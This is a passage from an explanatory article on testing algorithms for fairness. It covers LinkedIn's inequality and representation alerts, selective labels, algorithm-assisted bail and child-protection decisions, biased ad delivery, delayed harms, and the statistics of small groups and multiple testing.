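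LinkedIn therefore estimates what would happen if everyone in the targeted segment got the new version, and compares this with what would happen if they all kept the old one. For each arm of the experiment, it scales up the arm's total and adds the total for everyone outside the segment:

site-wide total = total outside the segment + (users in the segment / users in the arm) × total in the arm

It does the same for the sum of xᵢ^(1−ε), which gives everything needed to compute the index. The calculation assumes that people outside the segment behave as before, though on a social network they may react to what their contacts do.

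### Inequality between users and gaps between groups

The job-alert experiment shows why the Atkinson index cannot replace a comparison of groups. Each user either applies (1) or doesn't (0). Since 1 and 0 are their own square roots, the index at ε = 0.5 reduces to 1 − p, where p is the share of users who apply. It falls from 0.902 under the old model to 0.897 under the new one. A team that relied on the index would conclude that the new model had made the service more equal, although the gap between groups had grown.

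Overall inequality can change without changing the gap between groups, and the gap can change without changing overall inequality. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, give an example with six people in two groups. If a richer person in one group swaps places with a poorer person in the other, the gap can vanish while overall inequality stays the same. If people share only with members of their own group, overall inequality falls but the gap remains.

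Ghosh and colleagues studied about 174,600 Twitter users whose accounts other researchers had matched to US voter records. For each day of 2021, they calculated how unequally likes and retweets were spread across these users, and how far each demographic group's average was from the average across groups. Days with more overall inequality tended to have larger gaps by gender, race and age. The rank correlations reached 0.61 for single characteristics and 0.78 for combinations of two. The correlations were weaker when the researchers compared only the best-off and worst-off groups, and the relationship was not significant for political affiliation alone.

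That partly supports using overall inequality as a stand-in when a company has no demographic data. But a single viral post could raise both measures on the same day, and a correlation produced that way wouldn't show how the measures respond when the company changes its algorithm. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their result is only a correlation and call for A/B tests to settle the matter.

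### LinkedIn's reviews of its experiments

Saint-Jacques and colleagues calculated the index for every experiment that LinkedIn ran over a year. Some of the most useful results came from changes that teams had expected to affect nobody. One team promoted a feature and checked whether this drew people away from the rest of the site. On average it did not, but engagement became more unequal, and the company eventually cancelled the change. Kahn mentions tests of a page's background colour and of whether people reset a password by text message or by email. Saint-Jacques told him that even these apparently neutral changes could affect some users differently. A team that expects no effect and sees none on average has little reason to look further, so an automatic check is especially valuable for such changes.

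Changes that reduced inequality often did so by bringing in people who seldom used LinkedIn. In one experiment, new members got one or two notifications in their first week encouraging them to build a network. Average engagement rose, and inequality fell because the notifications mainly helped people who were about to stop using the site. Faster pages and improvements to an app for slow connections had a similar effect, probably because the least active members tend to have slower phones and connections.

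LinkedIn's main example is Instant Job Notifications, which alerts active job seekers to a suitable opening within minutes of its appearance. For confidentiality, LinkedIn multiplied its published results by a random positive number. The published table lists engagement gains of 6.72% among members with weak networks and 2.66% among those with strong ones. Both groups did gain, but the true size of the gains is unknown, and the ratio between them is meaningful only if LinkedIn used the same number for both.

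The researchers suggest two reasons for the result. People with weak networks were less likely to hear about these jobs from a contact. Some people, women in particular, also hold back from applying when they see that many others already have, and an early alert reaches them before many have applied. Both are plausible, but the experiment measured the effect of the notifications and did not test why they worked.

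Each month, a central team at LinkedIn also met the people whose experiments had raised or lowered inequality the most, often without intending to. The team encouraged them to continue if inequality had fallen, but otherwise usually recommended looking for the users who were losing out, for example by country or strength of network.

The reviews were not binding. Kahn reports that product managers had to consider a change's effect on inequality but could launch it even if it increased inequality. For instance, LinkedIn might launch a change that helped business leaders with large followings and hurt members with few connections, after discussing how to soften the harm. The published lessons are also biased, because reviewers looked at the most extreme results among thousands, and some results are extreme by chance. Saint-Jacques and colleagues give examples of changes that had a neutral average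 effect but unequal effects across members, but they do not say how often this happened.

### Distance from equal representation

For characteristics that LinkedIn does record, such as gender, it later built a second alarm. Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, call its measure the deviation from equal representation, or DER. For k groups with average outcomes μ₁ to μₖ, it is

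D = k/(k − 1) × Σᵢ ( μᵢ / Σⱼ μⱼ − 1/k )²

The fraction is each group's share of the sum of the averages. If all the averages are equal, every share is 1/k and D is 0. If only one group has any of the outcome, D is 1. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

D = ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂) )²

In the job-alert experiment, D is (2/18)² ≈ 0.0123 under the old model and (2.6/18.6)² ≈ 0.0195 under the new one, so the new model moved the service further from parity. Because the formula uses averages, group B counts as much as group A even though the groups differ in size. Squaring removes the sign, so a team has to check the averages to see which group is ahead.

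DER depends only on the ratio between the groups' rates, so it can fall even when the effect gap favours the group that was already ahead. Suppose another model raised applications from 10% to 11% in group A and from 8% to 8.9% in group B. Group A gained more, 1.0 points against 0.9, and the group gap grew from 2.0 points to 2.1. But group B's rate grew faster in proportion, by about 11% against 10%, so DER falls from 0.0123 to 0.0111. Friedberg and colleagues give a similar example, in which one group starts with 60% of all job views and receives 55% of the benefit of a change. The change favours that group, yet DER falls from 0.04 to 0.03, because 55% is less than the share the group already had.

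DER can also rise or fall in the same experiment depending on whether the team counts the people who applied or those who did not. DER fell for applying. For not applying, the rates would go from 90% to 89% in group A and from 92% to 91.1% in group B, so DER would rise. Readers can see all of this if the team publishes each group's rates under both models. If it publishes only a DER value or an effect gap, they have to trust its choice of measure.

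Equal averages across groups are a form of demographic parity, applied to what people do rather than to what the model selects. Friedberg and colleagues accept that equal averages are not the same as fairness, since groups may want different things from the site. They use DER as a reason to look more closely at an experiment, and it can support little more than that.

### How reliable the alerts are

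LinkedIn was running hundreds of A/B tests a day, each with many measures. The usual 5% threshold would have produced constant false alerts by chance. Friedberg and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, a result triggers an alert only if chance would produce one that extreme no more than once in 20,000 times.

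To test whether so strict a rule would miss real problems, the researchers simulated 1,000 experiments with data that resembled LinkedIn's, with many zeros and a few very large values. Each experiment had a 5% chance of containing a real difference in how two groups responded. Over 100 repetitions, the DER alerts produced no false alarms and detected 73.9% of the real differences. They detected 85% of the differences of at least 1% of the average outcome, and 96% of the largest changes in representation.

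The researchers also compared the two groups' effects directly. This method caught 78.3% of the real differences, but its false discovery rate was 80.9%, and they call it "essentially unusable".

An effect gap is still worth calculating despite that verdict. In the simulation, a change with no group difference multiplies both groups' outcomes by the same factor. If the groups start at 10 and 8, a 10% rise adds 1.0 to one and 0.8 to the other. A test for differences in points would correctly flag this gap, but the simulation would count the flag as a false alarm. DER avoids the problem because the ratio between the groups has not changed. Friedberg and colleagues instead cite a known weakness of similar methods with data that vary over time, but this should not affect an ordinary comparison of randomised users at one point in time. The more likely lesson is that a team must decide whether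 it cares about points or proportions before it counts false alarms.

### Finding the people behind an alert

In 2021, LinkedIn ran more than 100 experiments in an effort to get members to visit more often, for example by encouraging them to post and build their networks. It kept 2% of members as a holdout, without any of the new features, to measure the combined effect. The DER system raised an alert between 22 October and 7 November. Members with the new features viewed more jobs and pages than the holdout, but the gains had gone more to men than to women.

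The researchers used a causal tree to find out which members accounted for this result. The method starts with all the users in an experiment and searches a list of characteristics for the split that gives the strongest evidence of different effects on the two sides. It then splits each part in the same way. LinkedIn keeps only divisions that produce cohorts whose confidence intervals do not overlap, and often no division meets this criterion. Finally, it measures the effect in each cohort again on data that was not used to choose the splits. Reusing the same data would make the differences look too large, because the method picks splits partly because chance exaggerated the differences between them.

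The researchers gave the tree 15 characteristics, including country, number of connections, gender and recent activity. It singled out dormant members, who had not been active recently. Among them, men visited more in response to the new features, while women visited less. Among active members, men and women responded about equally. A comparison of all men with all women would have revealed the gap, but not that it came from dormant members. LinkedIn could now work on what it was offering that group.

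By January 2022, when the company had fully released all the changes, average gains had grown and the evidence behind the alert had weakened. The estimates still favoured men, but the confidence intervals for dormant men and women now overlapped. Friedberg and colleagues think that later changes probably repaired some of the damage. Chance may also explain the shift, because results extreme enough to trigger an alert tend to shrink when measured again. The October result was a real warning, but it would have predicted the long-term effect poorly.

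Some companies also look for affected groups by training a model to predict a change's effect on each person, then averaging the predictions over each group. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, warn that these averages can be wrong even when the model is trained on data from a randomised experiment. Training minimises error over everyone and shrinks the predicted differences between people to avoid fitting noise. The predictions can therefore be right on average but too high for one group and too low for another. Including group membership as an input does not reliably solve this.

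Persson and colleagues test for the error by comparing a group's average prediction with the plain difference between treatment and control users in that group. They correct the predictions only partly, and less for groups with noisy data, because a full correction would often overshoot. This may help a company that needs individual predictions to decide whom to target, but a fairness check can use the plain difference directly.

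### When inequality falls because the best-off lose

DER and the Atkinson index can both improve when some people become worse off and nobody gains. Suppose a third job-alert model leaves group B's application rate at 8% but cuts group A's from 10% to 8%. DER drops to 0 because the gap between the groups is gone, but 18,000 fewer people in group A apply for a job each week. Similarly, if the user who visits three times a week starts visiting once, like the other user, the Atkinson index falls from 0.067 to 0, which indicates perfect equality.

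Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common methods for making models fair routinely level down, because they define fairness purely as the absence of a gap between groups. A cancer-screening model that works better for one group could become "fair" by missing more of that group's cancers. The Google classifier did something similar when it narrowed a gap by flagging more innocent items from everyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down hurts people without helping anyone, and that it wastes an opportunity to help those who were worse off to begin with.

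Their objection applies only to losses to a better-off group that help nobody else. A loss to one group can help another if both compete for the same vacancies, because fewer applications from group A might mean more job offers for group B. A team would have to measure offers as well as application rates to detect this.

A fall in an outcome is not always a loss. LinkedIn found that grouping notifications reduced inequality, mainly by affecting its most active members. Someone whose post drew 55 reactions might get one notification for the first and another after ten, instead of 55. These members may have visited less, but many of them were probably glad to get fewer notifications. Whether this counts as levelling down depends on whether visits are good for people, which an experiment that only counts visits cannot establish.

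The simplest protection is to report the group effects next to any measure of inequality. For the third job-alert model, the effects are −2 points and 0, which show that one group lost and neither gained. Another option is to combine the Atkinson index, A, with the total. Saint-Jacques and colleagues define the value of an outcome as the total multiplied by (1 − A). For the two users, this value falls from 4 × 0.933 ≈ 3.7 visits before the change to 2 × 1 = 2 after it, even though their visits are now perfectly equal.

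Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace the demand for equal rates with a minimum rate that every group must reach. With a minimum of 9%, the third model would fail for both groups. The new model in the original experiment would also fail, because it leaves group B at 8%, and it could pass only by raising that rate. But a minimum does not limit the gap between groups, so a model with rates of 30% in group A and 9% in group B would pass.

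## Why a model can pass one stage and fail the other

The new job-alert model passed its fairness test on stored data, and the live experiment then showed that it helped only group A. Both results can be right, because the step from "the model passed its development test" to "the model will be fair in use" depends on four further claims:

1. The outcome in the stored data is the one that matters.
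2. The data include outcomes for the cases that the new model will choose.
3. People will respond to the model as the test assumes.
4. If a model is equally accurate for every group, every group will do equally well out of it.

Engineers seldom write these claims down. Evidence from hospitals, courts and advertising shows that each of them can be false.

### When the data record the wrong outcome

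The best-known example is the healthcare algorithm that treated patients' costs as a measure of their needs. American health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex conditions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that these programmes have limited places, so the score has to identify the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues audited the algorithm in 2019 and found that Black patients were less likely to get a place than equally sick white patients, who had better access to care and therefore higher bills.

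*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so an ordinary development test would have missed the racial bias. Suppose that patients with three chronic illnesses cost $6,000 a year if they are white and $4,500 if they are Black. Even if a model predicts both figures exactly, a programme that takes everyone with predicted costs above $5,000 will admit only the white patients.

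*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites Obermeyer and colleagues' estimate that removing the bias would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure should not be applied to health care in general because, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, the audit covered a single algorithm at one academic medical centre.

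A team can check for this problem with little extra work if its records contain more than one plausible outcome, as the health data did. If a model looks fair on one outcome and unfair on another, the team has to decide which one matters, and more data on the first will not help. A live experiment will also miss the problem if it measures the same wrong outcome, as a trial of the health algorithm would have if it had measured only spending.

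### When outcomes are missing

Even a well-chosen outcome may be unknown for many relevant people. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them, and a job service learns whether someone responds to an alert only if it sends one. Researchers call the known outcomes selective labels because an earlier person or system selected which cases would have them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy measured on these cases may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people judges refused to release would not have reoffended.

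Suppose a bank tests a new model on past applicants from two groups, A and B. In each group, 100 people get a score of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of repaying. Loan officers had approved most of these applicants in group A but fewer than half in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with score 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Got a loan | 90 | 40 |
| Repaid it | 72 | 36 |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 80% | 90% |
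| Possible rate among all 100 | 72% to 82% | 36% to 96% |

The borrowers' repayment record suggests that the model underrates group B. But the officers may have lent in group B only to applicants with excellent references, which are not among the model's inputs. If half of the other 60 applicants would have repaid, the true repayment rate is 66%, and the model overrates group B. So we can't tell from these data whether the model underrates or overrates group B.

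Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, note that this problem affects every measure of disparity that depends on the true outcome, unless the researcher makes further assumptions. Demographic parity is unaffected because it uses only selection rates. For the other measures, a common fix is to train a second model on the people with known outcomes and use it to predict the missing ones. In the example, the second model would probably predict a repayment rate of about 90% for the rejected applicants in group B. The fix works only if accepted and rejected people who look alike in the data really are alike, and the references give reason to doubt that.

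Differences between decision-makers can sometimes supply the missing outcomes. New York City's courts assign cases to bail judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others. The lenient judges' cases therefore show how people behave when released, including those a stricter judge would have detained. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used this variation to test a machine learning model that had no data on race. The model recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Few companies assign cases at random to reviewers of varying strictness, but those that do could use the same method.

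### Reweighting old records

Online services have an advantage over banks and courts, because software chose what each user saw and can store the probability of each choice. If the old system chose partly at random, engineers can estimate how a new one would have done by reweighting the old records. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, and the usual correction is inverse-propensity weighting. For n logged visits with outcomes rᵢ, the estimate is

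(1/n) × Σᵢ ( probability under the new system / probability under the old system ) × rᵢ

Suppose the old system showed a job with probability 0.1 and the new one would show it with probability 0.5. Each logged click then counts five times. If the old system showed the job on 1,000 of 10,000 visits and got 100 clicks, the new system would show it on about 5,000 visits and probably get about 500 clicks, or 5% of all 10,000 visits.

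The weights cause trouble for a group that rarely saw the job. Let b be the old probability, e the new one and c the share of people who click when they see the job. The standard error of the estimate is

√( (e²c/b − e²c²) / n )

and it grows quickly as b shrinks. For the example above, the 95% confidence interval is 5.0% ± 1.0 points. Now take another group with the same number of visits and the same interest in the job, to which the old system showed it only once in 200 visits. That leaves 50 showings and 5 clicks, each of which counts 100 times. The estimate is still 5.0%, but the interval is now ± 4.4 points, and a single extra click would move the estimate by a full point. A live experiment with 10,000 visits per group under the new system would give ± 0.4 points for both.

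Engineers often cap large weights to make such estimates more stable. With a cap of 20, the second group's estimate would drop to 1.0% while the first group's stayed at 5.0%, creating a gap of four percentage points between two groups with identical interest in the job. If the old system never showed the job to a group, there is no data to reweight, and the company has to collect some by showing the job to some of the group's members.

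Reweighting also assumes that people react to an item the same way however often the service shows it. For example, people may click on a job when it is an occasional surprise but be less likely to click once they see it regularly.

### Judges who see a risk score

In courts and public agencies, a model usually advises an official who is free to ignore it. A development test checks the model's advice, but what happens to people depends on the official's decision.

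Some of the best evidence comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one before trial. It uses age and criminal history but neither race nor gender. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even.

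In the first 1,891 cases, the judge demanded cash bail about a quarter of the time with or without the PSA. But by Imai and colleagues' counts, cash bail fell from 21% to 16% of women and rose from 26% to 28% of men, so the gender gap grew from 5 points to 12. The 95% margin on that growth is about 9 points either way, so the raw counts are compatible with no change. A further analysis compared men and women with the same estimated risk and found a significantly wider gap for the riskier cases when the outcome was violent crime. This analysis assumes that the researchers' data captured what the judge knew. The gap between white and non-white men barely changed. The evidence is only suggestive, but a score that doesn't use gender may have widened a gender gap through the way a judge used it.

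Did the judge's decisions at least become more accurate? The trial has selective labels too, because nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, got round this by using the randomisation. The two halves of the cases should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signed promise. Each of these people gets either a correct release or unnecessary bail, so

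change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

and the court's records do show correct releases. In the interim counts, people who signed a promise and committed no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the PSA and 53.1% with it. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by an estimated 0.7 points, far too little to distinguish from chance.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the PSA's recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy on any outcome, although the judge agreed with the recommendations 5.6 points more often after seeing them. Following the recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white arrestees. Meta's language model Llama 3 was also too harsh when the researchers prompted it to act as the judge. Llama 3 is now old, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but the same method would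 work just as well for testing them.

In the final results, for cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the court had the PSA, compared with 58% when it did not. But the share of all arrestees who went on to commit a new crime was similar, at 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, and measures of racial fairness did not change.

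Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave if released on a signed promise but not if released on cash bail. If so, even a perfectly accurate score could have prevented very little misconduct, and testing its accuracy would not have revealed this.

The way an agency presents a score can matter as much as the score itself. Kentucky judges already knew whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high when, in June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for the first two categories. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that 90% of cases fell into those categories just before the law, but judges had waived money bail in only 32% of them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side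 of the cutoff for high risk, before and after the law. The recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for cases near the cutoff. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a release that went wrong if the state had recommended it. The scoring formula did not change, so a development test would have produced the same result before and after the law.

An earlier version of the study, Albright (2023), also reported that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others did. The abstract of the 2025 version drops this finding, so it is best treated as tentative. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that sentencing judges also departed from an algorithm's recommendations in systematic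 ways, and that adopting the algorithm brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Following every recommendation might not have been fairer, since simulations of full compliance in Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that racial disparities might have grown slightly and that defendants under 23 would have faced relatively more imprisonment.

People using a questionable model can also make its results fairer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 participants at an American child-protection agency, where teams of social workers decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. For a random subset of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would end up in foster care. Foster care placement depends partly on the agency's own past decisions, so a careful reviewer might well have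 rejected the score for predicting the wrong outcome.

The trial measured harm from hospital records instead. Access to the score cut hospital visits for injuries by 6 percentage points, or 29%, without raising the number of investigations. It also halved the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income. Workers had previously investigated low-scoring Black children more often than other low-scoring children, but with the score they investigated both groups at about the same rate. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation. They estimate that the algorithm alone would have created new disparities in investigations of Hispanic and low-income children, which the workers avoided. These workers had helped design the tool and knew what it left out, so an agency that simply installs a similar score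 may not get the same result.

### When equal accuracy brings unequal results

The job-alert model's output goes directly to users, and its scores were accurate for both groups. The model might still help only one group, because accurate scores are not always useful.

Suppose the service can send each user one of two openings. In group A, users have a 10.6% chance of applying for the opening that suits them better and a 9.4% chance of applying for the other. In group B, the chances are 8.6% and 7.4%. The old model cannot predict which opening suits a user better, so it picks at random, and the application rates are 10.0% for group A and 8.0% for group B. The new model can predict this for group A, which raises that group's rate to 10.6%. For group B, it gives both openings a score of 8.0%. That score is accurate, since 8.0% of the people who get it do apply, but it doesn't help the model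 choose between the openings, so group B's rate stays at 8.0%, as in the experiment.

Before launch, the engineers could have caught this version of the problem by also checking how well the model ranks openings within each group, but not a problem that arises outside the model.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, placed a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They asked Facebook to show it to men and women aged 18 and over, but men saw it about 2.53 million times and women about 1.98 million. The difference was largest at ages 35 to 44, where men saw it 45% more often than women.

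Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, at an average rate of 0.167% against 0.131%, which is evidence against the idea that Facebook's algorithm had learned that women were less interested. Women also made up most of Facebook's active users. Lambrecht and Tucker found no sign that the gap in who saw the advertisement was larger in countries where fewer women worked or went to school.

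The remaining explanation was price. Facebook sells each chance to show an advertisement by auction, and other companies bid more for women, who make many household purchases. An algorithm that gets the most for an advertiser's money will therefore tend to show the advertisement to men. In separate data, Lambrecht and Tucker found that the extra cost of reaching women was greatest in the age range where women missed out most. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, a click cost around 12 cents on average for both sexes, and only a small fraction of a cent more for women. A small difference can still decide who wins an auction, so the explanation is plausible, but Lambrecht and Tucker did not randomise prices and cannot prove it.

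A development test could have confirmed that Facebook predicted clicks equally well for both sexes without revealing that women saw the advertisement less often. A team that counted only clicks after launch would also have missed this, because men clicked 3,570 times and women 3,507 times. At their actual click rate, women would have clicked nearly 4,500 times if they had seen the advertisement as often as men did. Lambrecht and Tucker also tried to balance delivery by running a separate campaign for each sex, but the platform rejected the campaigns because US law forbids aiming a job advertisement at only one sex.

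### When the experiment ends too soon

A live experiment that finds no harm does not show that the model is fair, though some teams conclude that it does. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, cautions against treating any passed test as proof that a model is fair. A live experiment compares the new model with an old one that may itself have been unfair, and it usually ends within three months, while some harms take longer to appear.

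Suppose the new job-alert model sends group B slightly less interesting openings, which leads 2% of the group's users to switch off their alerts each month. After two weeks, about 1% have switched them off, and the group's application rate has fallen from 8.0% to 7.92%. With 50,000 group B users on each model, the margin of error is about 0.34 points, four times the loss, so the team would reasonably report no significant harm. After a year at the same pace, more than a fifth of group B would have switched off their alerts, and the application rate would be about 6.3%.

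Retraining can also turn a small error into a lasting one. Suppose 5% of people in both groups would apply for a certain kind of job, and the service stops sending it to any group whose measured rate falls below 4%. The service first tries the job on 1,000 people in group A and 100 in group B. Chance alone will push the measured rate below the cutoff about 6% of the time in group A and 26% of the time in group B. Once the service stops sending the job to a group, it collects no more data to correct the mistake. The service tends to correct an error in the other direction, because it keeps sending the job and soon learns how many people apply. An experiment that ends before the model retrains will not detect these effects.

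Liu and colleagues brought such delays into the study of fairness with *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), which analyses how lending changes borrowers' credit scores. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repaying, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will, left to itself, lend only to people with a p of at least 0.8, and even the weakest of them gain 30 points on average. Now suppose a fairness rule makes the bank lend more to a disadvantaged group. New borrowers with a p of 0.7 gain 7.5 points on average, but those with a p of 0.6 lose 15. Liu and colleagues showed that demographic parity and equal true positive rates can each help or hurt the group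 they are meant to protect, depending on how far they push lending. An experiment that counted loans in the first month would record a success in both cases.

That analysis covers effects only one step ahead. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues simulated lending and other decisions over many rounds and found that a rule's early effects can be a poor guide to its later ones. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) adds the problem of missing outcomes. A decision-maker that sees outcomes only for the people it accepts cannot directly measure the disparity it is trying to reduce over time, and measuring it among those people alone can mislead. The proposed remedy combines observed data with predictions of the missing outcomes, so it depends on how accurate those predictions are for people the system has rejected.

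Most of what researchers know about these slow effects comes from theory and simulation. Simulations show how a model that looks harmless in its first month could later hurt a group, but there is little evidence on how often this happens to real users.

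## Small groups, missing group data and early stopping

Even a harm that begins on the first day can go undetected if it affects a small group, because averages over few people are noisy. The job-alert experiment could detect the effect gap only because group B, though a tenth of the users, still had 50,000 people on each model.

### How many users a group needs

The effect gap combines four averages, one for each group under each model, and all four add noise. If p is the application rate and n the number of users, with 1 for the new model and 0 for the old, the standard error of the gap is

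√( p_A1(1 − p_A1)/n_A1 + p_A0(1 − p_A0)/n_A0 + p_B1(1 − p_B1)/n_B1 + p_B0(1 − p_B0)/n_B0 )

For the job alert, this comes to 0.18 percentage points. The effect gap of 0.6 points is more than three times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

If group B had only 5,000 users on each model, the standard error would rise to 0.55 points, and the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.6 would run from about −0.5 to 1.7. The new model may have widened the gap between the groups by well over a point, or narrowed it by half a point. Adding users from group A would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the noise comes from group B.

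Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. For a true effect gap of 0.6 points, the power is about 90% with 50,000 group B users on each model and about 20% with 5,000. Experimenters usually aim for 80%, which would take about 35,000 users per model. To detect a gap half as large with the same power, they would need roughly four times as many.

Low power also makes the gaps a team finds look too big. With 5,000 group B users on each model, an estimate has to exceed about 1.07 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 0.6 points, every significant estimate in the right direction overstates it by at least three quarters. A company that looks only at significant results for its smallest groups will miss most of the real gaps and overestimate the ones it finds.

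### Testing many groups and measures

At the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises quickly with the number of comparisons. A team that compares five pairs of groups on four measures makes 20 comparisons. If these are independent and the groups don't actually differ, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The Bonferroni correction, which LinkedIn's DER alerts use, would lower the threshold for each of the 20 comparisons to 0.25%. Even with 50,000 group B users on each model, that would cut the power to detect the 0.6-point gap from about 90% to about 60%.

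The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a team flags, instead of the chance of having any. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

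p-value at rank k ≤ 0.05 × k/m

It then flags that result and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.03. The limits for these ranks are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the procedure flags the first four results, assuming none of the 15 larger p-values meets its own limit. Bonferroni would flag only the first. The looser rule makes sense for deciding which gaps to investigate, when a false alarm wastes little more than an analyst's time.

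Neither correction works if the team leaves out comparisons it made but did not report. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that an auditor can hide real bias by choosing the most favourable of many fairness measures. They urge auditors to report every measure they test.

### Chance gaps in development tests

Stored data are only a sample of the cases a model will process, so a fair model can show a gap between groups in a development test by chance. A permutation test estimates how big such gaps tend to be. Engineers shuffle the group labels, recalculate the gap, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real labels give a bigger gap than 95% of the shuffles, they conclude that the model treats the groups differently. The test is popular because it works with almost any fairness measure and needs no formula for how that measure varies.

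A simple permutation test can raise too many false alarms. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated a classifier that missed 10% of the positive cases in both groups, so its false negative rates were equal. Each group had 200 people, with about 160 positive cases in group A and only 40 in group B. The simple test found a gap in 12% of the simulations, when it should have found one in 5%.

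Shuffling causes the problem because it gives each group about 100 positive cases, while the real groups have 160 and 40. The gap between false negative rates varies less when the positive cases are split evenly. Its standard error is about 4.2 points after shuffling but 5.3 points in the real groups, so the test flags ordinary gaps as unusual. The test checks whether the two groups are alike in every respect, and they are not, even though the model makes mistakes equally often in both.

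The remedy is to divide each gap by its own standard error, which statisticians call studentizing. If f is a group's false negative rate and n⁺ its number of positive cases, the test compares values of

(f_A − f_B) / √( f_A(1 − f_A)/n⁺_A + f_B(1 − f_B)/n⁺_B )

In the simulation, this reduced false alarms to 4.9%. A basic bootstrap, which resamples people within each group instead of shuffling the labels, still gave 10.8%. DiCiccio and colleagues also tested FairTest, an open-source tool that did not studentize. They simulated a model whose errors were uncorrelated with a characteristic such as age but varied much more at some ages than at others. FairTest reported a correlation in 75% of the simulations, while the corrected test reported one in 4%.

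Studentizing requires reasonably large samples, which are often unavailable for combinations of characteristics, such as Native American women under 25. Ferrara and colleagues propose a Bayesian test for these groups. They count the people the model selects and rejects, inside and outside the group, and use the test if any of the four counts is below 30. The test starts by treating all selection rates as equally plausible, updates on the counts, and draws many pairs of rates that fit the data, one for the group and one for everyone else. If the middle 95% of the gaps between the paired rates excludes zero, the test reports a disparity.

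Some groups are too small for any test to detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, at least six people in a group of ten must be rejected before the evidence of a disadvantage is significant. If it rejects half of all people, nine of the ten must be rejected. If it rejects 90%, a group in which everyone is rejected must still have at least 35 members, because 34 people could all be rejected by chance more than 2.5% of the time.

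Many auditors ignore sample size and flag any gap above a fixed limit. Ferrara and colleagues tried a limit of 10 points on 20 random splits of criminal-justice records. For one small group, the gap exceeded the limit in about half the splits, but their test consistently showed too little evidence. In census income data, a large group had a gap that was below the limit but clearly not due to chance. Their method tests each group separately, so an audit of dozens of groups would still need a correction for multiple testing.

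### When group membership is unknown

All these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had given their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Most groups in such a sample would be small, and people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to adjust statistically for who had answered. The adjusted results got the direction of bias right, but their estimates of its size were hard to trust.

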